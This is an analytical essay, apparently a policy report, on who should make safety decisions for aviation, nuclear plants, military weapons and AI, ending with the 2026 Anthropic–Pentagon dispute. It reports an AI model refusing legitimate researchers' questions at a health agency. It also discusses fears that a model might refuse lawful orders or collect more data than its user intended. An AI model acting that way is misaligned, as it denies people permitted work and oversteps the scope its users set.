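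A law passed in December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now approves each new engineer who acts on its behalf and assigns its own staff to advise them. Companies may not interfere with these engineers or stop them from talking to the agency, and must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA may not delegate decisions about new critical features until it has checked the underlying assumptions, including those about pilots' behaviour.

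In 2024, an expert panel created by law found that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against these engineers harder but not impossible. An AI regulator could similarly deputise a developer's safety researchers, and would be even more tempted to, since few other people understand the models. The MAX case suggests that the regulator should first make sure that researchers can report to it without the company's permission, and that the company can't dismiss them without the regulator's knowledge.

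### Inspectors who live near the plant

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it now normally has at least two at each site. They work there every day, attend the plant's meetings, read its records and walk around its control room. They remain independent of the plant because the commission employs them, and it normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

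Federal rules give these inspectors the same immediate, unfettered access as regular plant employees, provided they follow the same safety and security procedures. The company must provide an office and may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. Unlike the employee-like access Altman promised, this access is required by law, and the company can't negotiate limits on it.

Each nuclear plant's licence lists the equipment that must be working and how long the plant may keep running without it. The company can't relax these limits by itself. If the time runs out, the operators must shut down the reactor, whether or not an inspector is there. Resident inspectors check that the operators follow the rule and report to the commission, which can order a shutdown if the operators don't comply. The inspectors don't run the plant, and they don't usually order it to stop.

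The system has failed too. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through the thick steel of the reactor's lid over several years, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors were on site but missed the significance of what they could see. The commission had the power to shut the plant, and in late 2001 it was worried enough about cracks at similar plants to draft an order that would have closed Davis-Besse by the end of the year. It hesitated and let the plant run until February 2002, and workers found the hole in March.

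A similar scheme for frontier developers would need few inspectors. Six at each of five companies would make 30, far fewer than the nuclear commission already employs at power plants. Finding inspectors who could follow a discussion of a training run would be harder, as would keeping them when the companies could pay much more. The government could recruit people with experience at organisations such as METR and Apollo, whose staff are learning in these first assessments which records and conversations matter. It could also borrow the rule on equipment and require developers to suspend an agent's outside access whenever its monitors had been down for more than a few minutes. The engineer on call would suspend the access, and the inspector could check the next morning that this had happened.

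## How armed forces assign safety decisions

Civilian regulators have little say over weapons, so armed forces write most of their own safety rules. They follow the principle of mission command, which leaves decisions to people on the spot, but also that of system safety, which reserves the most dangerous decisions for senior officials.

### Mission command and system safety

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. Prussian officers developed the idea in the nineteenth century because orders from a distant headquarters were often out of date when they arrived. Suppose an officer is ordered to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross the river, but the refugees arrive at a ford instead. An officer who knows the purpose of the order can move to the ford rather than stay at the bridge. The reasoning resembles Hayek's argument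 about markets, because a shared purpose helps coordinate people who act on local knowledge, as prices do.

The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) lists accepting risk among its seven principles. System safety, the engineering practice of finding hazards in equipment before they hurt anyone, restricts who may accept risk. The American standard for it is MIL-STD-882E, which the Pentagon last changed in September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. Engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability, which together determine its level of risk. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone or cause at least $10 million in losses. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, and a marginal one could cause someone to miss a day's work. The probabilities below come from the standard's appendix and refer to the life of a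 single item, such as one gun.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
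| Improbable (under 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of risk determines who may accept it. A presentation by NDIA (2014), an American defence industry association, quotes the Pentagon's purchasing rules. The programme manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, and high risks go to the component acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying equipment for a whole service, such as the Army. The relevant official must accept each risk before the equipment exposes anyone to it. A representative of the future users must also agree to every serious or high risk.

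### One AI hazard in the matrix

Suppose the Army is buying a gun that protects bases from drones. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, decides whether an approaching object is a hostile drone. The hazard is that the gun mistakes a friendly helicopter for a hostile drone and shoots it down, which would be catastrophic. Helicopters will fly past the gun about 2,000 times over its life. If each pass carries a 1 in 1 million chance of a mistaken shot, the chance of at least one over the gun's life is about 1 in 500. That probability is classed as occasional, which makes the risk high for a catastrophic hazard, so the decision goes to the top of the Army's purchasing organisation.

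The engineers then add a radio check that prevents nine out of ten such mistakes. The chance falls to 1 in 5,000, which lowers the risk to "serious", so the programme executive officer may accept it. The programme manager could accept it only if the chance fell below 1 in 1 million.

These estimates are hard to support with evidence. To be 95% confident that the classifier errs on fewer than 1 in 1 million passes, testers would have to see about 3 million passes without a mistake. In practice they would rely on simulation and judgement, and small differences in judgement can change who decides. An engineer who revises an estimate from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,100 moves the decision down a rank, whether or not they intend to.

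Because probabilities for software are unreliable, the standard adds a separate procedure. Engineers grade a software function by the harm it could do and how much control it has, and the grade determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. Software that can fire a gun before anyone could intervene gets the strictest grade, which requires analysis of its design and code as well as special safety tests. If the programme skips that work, the risk counts as high. But reading a classifier's code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends mostly on its training. Engineers can follow the procedure fully and still know less about a classifier than they would about ordinary software.

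NDIA explains that a risk acceptance is also valid only for a particular configuration and environment. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes the standard's rule that someone has to accept the revised risk if accidents or experience after fielding show that the level of risk is different. A supplier that retrains the classifier every month could therefore need 12 reassessments a year.

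The two principles conflict when a commander wants to change a setting. Suppose drone attacks increase, and the base commander prefers a looser setting that lets the gun fire at less certain targets. This makes a mistaken shot at a helicopter ten times as likely, which returns the chance to 1 in 500 and the risk to high. Under mission command, the commander should choose the setting because it is part of the method, but under system safety, the looser setting is a new risk that only a senior official far away may accept.

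Armed forces partly avoid this conflict by having purchasing officials accept the risks of the equipment as designed and commanders accept the risks of an operation. A setting that changes how an AI system identifies targets involves both kinds of risk. Purchasing officials could test a range of settings and accept the risk of the whole range in advance, so that the commander could choose within it during an attack.

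### Who reviews an autonomous weapon

American policy adds a separate review for certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before the armed forces can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

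The review exempts some autonomous weapons, including those that people supervise and that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided the targets are objects rather than people. The gun in the example would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because such weapons often have only seconds to act, but it means that some of the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to think don't go through the review.

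According to Breaking Defense, the department's 2023 revision of the directive added a flowchart of decisions and a working group to guide programmes through the review, but no major new limits. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that connects sensors, analysts and weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead. The dispute affects who decides, because the three officials may never review a program that recommends targets to a person if it doesn't count as a weapon.

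The main British rule, Joint Service Publication 936, covers military AI in general. The November 2024 version requires "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of national standards on The Cove, an Australian Army website. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to answer for how it develops and uses AI, and government lawyers review whether new weapons are lawful. The British rule makes a named person inside the organisation that uses the system responsible, while in the American review, officials above the individual services decide. In both countries, the word "appropriate" does not specify how much time and information a person needs before their judgement counts.

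### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can attack them automatically or with an operator's consent. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because it was descending towards the battery in a similar way. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming at them. The Tornado hadn't answered the system's radio signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider air traffic and could reach their headquarters only through another battery. They had about a minute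 to decide, and they fired. The British board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The crew made the final decision, but earlier decisions by other people had largely determined it. The designers had chosen criteria broad enough to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, far more kinds than Iraq was likely to have. The rules of engagement let crews fire at such a missile in self-defence. Their training had focused on recognising threats and given little attention to false alarms.

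How far to trust the warning depended on how many friendly flights and Iraqi missiles to expect, which the crew couldn't see on their screen. Suppose the software mislabels 1 in 100,000 friendly flights as missiles and recognises every real missile. Over 40,000 friendly flights, the expected number of false warnings is 0.4. If intelligence officers expect only 0.1 real missiles of this kind in the whole campaign, 80% of warnings will be false. Headquarters was better placed than a battery crew to estimate the numbers of flights and missiles.

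On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the radar showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered only that the launchers be made ready, but someone had earlier set the system to automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. It also noted that about 60 batteries had been operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With 3 million chances, even an error rate of 1 in 1 million would produce about three errors. The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, a shared picture of the airspace, and more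 operator control over the system. The British inquiry also called for changes to the classification criteria, the rules for firing and the crews' training.

In the Tornado case, the battery crew had control but lacked the information to use it well, so giving them more control wouldn't have been enough. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person who only approves a computer's conclusion can provide "a veneer of human oversight" over an automated process. The crew had more power than that because they could have held fire, but they would have had to risk their lives on the software being wrong. The recommended narrower criteria and shared picture require work by people above the battery, and they also make it more useful to leave the decision with the crew.

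### Pressure for faster approval

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September 2026 instructions to speed up approvals of anti-drone weapons. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If an approver doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Approvers may give interim approval when tests suggest that a risk is low or manageable. The military services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

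Counting delay as a risk corrects a gap in the matrix, which covers the harm a gun might do but not the harm it might prevent. But officials now have a personal reason to approve a doubtful system, because refusing brings them more work and attention. The memo shifts the burden of proof onto those who object, as managers did before the *Challenger* launch, though not as far. Its effect will also depend heavily on whether approvers treat a retrained classifier as a material change.

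Hegseth is also moving some choices about autonomous weapons closer to the front, though the same reform centralises others. Project Agincourt is to produce an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its leaders had issued guidance by early December. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, commanders in each region would choose their own mix of systems, and the department would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) explains that a small Pentagon office has gained influence over budgets and testing priorities across the services.

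The Pentagon office best placed to question weapons test results has shrunk. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and the director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that much of its work duplicated other testing. The services still run their own tests, so the cut reduces independent checking more than testing itself. This matters more for AI weapons than for rifles, because fewer people outside a programme know how to judge an AI test.

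### What differs from civilian settings

In a hospital or a power plant, halting a system that may be unsafe is usually the safer choice, but in war it may let an attack through. Suppose helicopters pass the gun 40 times a month with four people aboard each time. With the radio check, the looser setting raises the chance of a mistaken shot from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million per pass, which adds about 0.00014 expected deaths a month. If the looser setting also stops two more of every 100 attacking drones, and each of those would have killed 0.5 people on average, it saves 0.01 lives per attacking drone. The looser setting is then the better choice at any base that expects more than about one attacking drone every six years.

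If dust and unfamiliar helicopters make the classifier 1,000 times less accurate than in testing, the looser setting is worth using only when more than about 14 drones attack a month. The commander knows how often drones attack, but people who collect results from many bases know more about the error rate. Facing an enemy is therefore a reason to let local commanders decide when to use a system, within limits that a central office sets using results from every base. It is also a reason to report results centrally, because an enemy who learns to fool one classifier can fool every copy.

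**Secrecy.** DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons were going through the Directive 3000.09 review. Publishing a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy, so outside researchers can't check its classifier as they checked OpenAI's agents, where they found traces the company had missed. The weapon's crew may not have clearance to see the test results either. Secrecy favours central decisions, because only a few senior people can see all the evidence, but it also makes their mistakes harder to discover.

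Unlike an engineer, who can resign over a release they think is reckless, a soldier must obey lawful orders, and risk alone doesn't make an order unlawful. The law also holds commanders responsible for how their forces fight. These rules favour giving approval authority to commanders, though not necessarily to the most senior ones. Juniors can still halt operations, as sailors do on aircraft carriers, but only because their superiors have ordered them in advance to do so.

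**Risk to one's own troops.** Soldiers at the base have good reason to care how well the gun works, because they suffer if it misses a drone. They therefore have a better claim to accept the risk for themselves than engineers at an AI company have to accept it for strangers. But the gun poses different risks to the helicopter's crew and to civilians who live under its line of fire. The case for local decisions is strong when the same people face danger from both the drones and the gun. When different groups face these dangers, as with the Patriot crew and the Tornado, someone responsible for both groups should set the limits.

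An army may go years without using a weapon in combat, so it has far less experience to learn from than an airline with thousands of flights a day. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a system validated in peacetime may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Their example is a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. Tuning the model to do well on one test range can make this worse. The risk of such failures favours central testing in varied conditions, since no single unit would see enough cases. Project Agincourt proposes using combat performance to choose systems, which would provide better evidence about common tasks than about rare mistakes. For example, a unit could use an automated gun for a year and praise it without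 ever being near a helicopter that the gun would have mistakenly shot down.

A defence ministry may write the safety rules for a weapon, buy it, use it and investigate its accidents, all without an outside regulator. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. Britain partly addressed this problem after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry criticised the ministry and its contractors for a careless safety case, and in 2010 the ministry set up a Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying from outside the chain of command. The lack of an outside regulator is a reason to have a central body like this, but not to move safety decisions up to commanders or purchasing officials who want the weapon.

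The United States relies more on Congress. In October 2026, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, reported on a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the central office that teaches these principles had filled only 3 of its 10 posts, so it could have given the projects little help.

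### AI companies' terms in military safety cases

Military safety rules also depend on words having fixed meanings. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and loosened them. In safety engineering, safety means that a system doesn't harm people or its surroundings, and engineers judge a specific system in a specific use against a risk limit that society has already accepted. AI developers often use the word to mean how well a general model follows human intentions. If a purchasing official accepts a developer's document as a safety case in the older sense, the armed forces may lower their standards without anyone deciding to.

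Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They base much of their argument on the ideas of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should help decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now make that decision themselves and use a supposed arms race with China to justify it. They expect this to hurt the United States because adversaries could more easily exploit unreliable systems.

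MIL-STD-882E limits this danger by leaving the decision to accept risk to government officials, whatever words a supplier uses. The danger remains if those officials can't tell what the supplier's evidence covers, which is more likely with a smaller testing office. Older methods don't solve the whole problem because they can't yet provide a trustworthy failure rate for a large neural network.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard, partly because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Their argument is less convincing for weapons that replace a human judgement. If a classifier shot down fewer friendly aircraft than tired crews do, more people would die if it weren't used. But an error in shared software can affect every battery on the same day, so a lower average error rate wouldn't be enough to show that the classifier was safer.

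### Letting the regulator move first

Zhang and colleagues model AI governance as a game in which one side moves first. They argue that companies should move first in civil uses and the regulator in military and safety-critical ones. Companies should have room to experiment in civil uses because errors such as a shop recommending the wrong product do little harm, and officials are bad at predicting which experiments will succeed. A wrong decision about nuclear weapons could be irreversible, and the company that supplied the software would bear only part of the loss, so the regulator should set standards before anyone uses the system.

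The paper argues for this division in words rather than deriving it by comparing results under the two arrangements. It cites a theorem showing that the first mover in such a game can do at least as well as it would if both sides moved at once. That favours letting a defence ministry go first only if the ministry shares the public's aims, but a ministry is also the customer and may be in a hurry. The argument is stronger for a body that neither buys nor uses the weapons, such as a parliament. A US Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

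### Different systems under one name

In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues object to treating military AI as one thing. They divide it into decision-support systems, weapons, logistics and planning tools, and office software, and show that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. For example, some drones have software that guides them over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen, in case the enemy jams the radio link. The main worry with that software is that the drone will hit the wrong object, while the main worry with a program that recommends targets is that people will accept its suggestions too readily.

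Who should decide depends on how well a system's mistakes are understood and how easily they can be reversed. A unit can choose its own software for scheduling repairs, because mistakes are usually visible and reversible. A commander can decide when to launch a drone that guides itself over the last stretch to its target, if testers have measured how often it strays. A swarm that coordinates its own attacks needs more central approval, because its members may interact in ways that nobody at the front has seen.

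Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for systems that meet two criteria. The system must depend on AI that brings particular risks, such as failing in unfamiliar conditions, and it must help decide or advise on the use of lethal force, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The criteria would cover programs that recommend targets, which a rule limited to autonomous weapons can miss. They would be hardest to apply to a general language model, which might summarise both repair logs and intelligence about a possible target. The officer using the model knows which task it is doing, but the supplier may not, unless the contract limits its use.

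## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who sets limits

Anthropic's terms barred the armed forces from using its general model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, replied that a supplier may not restrict lawful military operations. The dispute led to lawsuits in two courts in 2026.

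### From a contract to a blacklist

Much of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a separate version called Claude Gov. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users already ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance with those terms in place, after 18 months of vetting.

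That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's office also reviews some autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. A court released the emails at the end of June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic* (2026).

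On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials to include an "any lawful use" clause. Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

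Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

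Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin, the California judge, suspended the government's measures later that month. The appeals court declined to suspend the designation before it, and gave more weight to the military's needs in an active war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

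| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law that began in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be a bad motive? | Yes | No, but the dissenting judge said yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
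| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |

In California, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic also can't see what military users ask. It can change Claude only by training a replacement model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving.

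The government backed away from the claim about tampering, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It relied instead on its distrust of the company. Judge Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude only days before he called it a danger, and officials were still discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a newer model.

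The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies or disrupts its function. In the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task, so the court didn't need to find any danger of sabotage. RedState quotes him as calling this a "certainty" rather than a risk, although he had no reason to doubt that the company had "noble intentions".

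According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms. The majority accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The agency where Claude refused was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode is good evidence that trained limits can block legitimate work, but we can infer little from it about how often Claude Gov would refuse a commander.

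The majority also thought it significant that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This is compatible with Lin's finding, since a company that can't change an installed model still decides how the next one will behave. But the reasoning applies to every major developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The law firm, which criticises the ruling, asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills would also be a supply chain risk.

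Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as requiring malicious intent, like the older one. Both courts agreed that Anthropic had no such intent, so on her reading the designation was unlawful. She and the majority disagreed about what Congress meant by "manipulate", which didn't depend on how well Claude works.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse expects this one to, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.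 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

For now, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for building refusals into its AI, even if the supplier means well. The Pentagon was always free to buy from someone else, as Lin acknowledged. The scope of the exclusion is less clear, because by mid-October the Pentagon hadn't posted the formal order that Steptoe considers necessary to apply it broadly. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. The appeals court considered only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and a concern that Claude might refuse an order can be reasonable however well Claude would choose targets.

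### Reliability and purpose

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. On weapons, Amodei wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He presented this as an engineering judgement based on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and said he wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. But judging whether a model is reliable enough involves deciding how much risk is acceptable as well as estimating how likely it is to fail.

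Anthropic's engineers are well placed to make part of the estimate. They may know, for example, that the model becomes overconfident when two reports contradict each other, which a military tester might not think to check. But they can't watch the armed forces use Claude, and they know less than the Pentagon does about its sensors, its enemies' tricks and how quickly a crew could step in. An estimate for a real weapon needs both kinds of knowledge. Anthropic's warning should therefore count as strong evidence until someone tests the model in that weapon, but the company has no special standing to say how many mistaken killings would be too many.

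The judges' worries partly support Anthropic's warning. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but a model too unpredictable to be trusted to follow a lawful order is also a poor choice for selecting targets. Training Claude to refuse less often could reduce the Pentagon's fear that it will refuse when it should act, but make it more likely to act when it should hold back, which is what Anthropic fears.

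Anthropic's refusal over surveillance mostly concerns the purpose for which AI would be used. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. An agency might lawfully hold location records, social media posts and sightings of number plates, but lack the staff to combine them. A model could combine them into a file on every resident. Amodei also gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

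If Claude became extremely accurate, Anthropic would lose its stated reason for keeping it out of autonomous weapons, and its worry about accidentally collecting too much data. But the objection to mass surveillance itself would become stronger, because an accurate model would be better at it. Engineers can tell legislators how cheap such surveillance has become, but they have no more right than other citizens to decide whether the government should be allowed to do it.

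The builders' knowledge therefore doesn't give them authority over either question, though it is a strong reason to hear them on the first. Anthropic has the right to refuse a customer because it is the seller. An engineer who left the company last month knows almost as much about Claude's failures as those who stayed, but has no right to withhold Claude from anyone. A company that resold access to Claude could still turn down a customer even if it employed no engineers.

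### Lawful command and unreliable suppliers

The Pentagon's argument depends on four premises:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint should control the armed forces.
2. Commanders should be free to use any lawful means, and suppliers shouldn't decide what counts as lawful.
3. A supplier that can withhold or alter a tool during an operation can endanger lives.
4. Restrictions on use give the supplier that power.

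From these it follows that the armed forces shouldn't depend on a supplier that insists on restrictions.

Anthropic accepts the first premise. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The second premise is harder to apply than it looks. Some of the limits on autonomous weapons are in Pentagon policy rather than in law, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy, so a promise to stay within the law would allow more than the Pentagon allows today.

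Nobody disputes that withdrawing a tool mid-operation could be deadly, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Anthropic's terms were purely contractual. If a Pentagon officer had broken them, the company couldn't have seen it or stopped it, so the fear of a remote off switch was mistaken.

Other ways of losing the tool are more realistic. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. This would give a company the power to approve part of an operation, and a commander under attack might get no answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy, but if Michael's account is right, the offer was a bad idea. Officers can plan around a fixed limit by choosing another tool in advance, but if they can phone for an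 exception, they may rely on getting one and be refused or get no answer.

The model might also refuse an order that the contract allows. Tests before deployment can miss rare refusals as well as rare dangerous behaviour. According to Lawfare, the government was also concerned that Anthropic might build undisclosed limits into the model.

Changing the contract wouldn't remove this danger. A company could accept "all lawful uses" and still deliver a model that sometimes refuses, since no developer can fully predict what its model will do. Testing more widely and keeping a second supplier's model ready would protect a commander better than a clause. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts more weight on the uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason not to become dependent on such a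 vendor, but a much weaker reason for Hegseth's order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military.

### Freedom to decline and gaps in the law

Anthropic's case has three premises, and they don't all support the same conclusion:

1. The company knows about ways its model can fail that a customer may not discover in time.
2. A company may decline to sell its product for some uses, and the customer may buy elsewhere.
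3. The law doesn't yet deal with some of the things that AI makes possible.

On its own, the first premise supports a duty to warn the Pentagon. It would support a ban only if the Pentagon were likely to ignore the warning or couldn't understand it, and even then someone would have to explain why a private company should make the final decision.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) describes the original disagreement as an ordinary procurement dispute, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations, but he had also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If the Pentagon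 did have those alternatives, Anthropic could withhold its own product but couldn't block an operation.

The right to decline would be harder to defend if there were only one capable supplier, or if every supplier imposed the same limits. A refusal to sell would then work like a law that nobody had voted for. A refusal can have a similar effect once a customer has built its systems around a product. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Those operations evidently didn't need the two forbidden uses, but the fact that the Pentagon kept relying on Claude suggests that it couldn't switch quickly.

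The problem in the third premise is real, but it doesn't follow that a company should solve it. Anthropic can change its limits whenever it likes, as it did with its safety policy in the same month as the ultimatum. Its limits also cover only its own models, so Americans would be no better protected if a rival agreed to do the surveillance.

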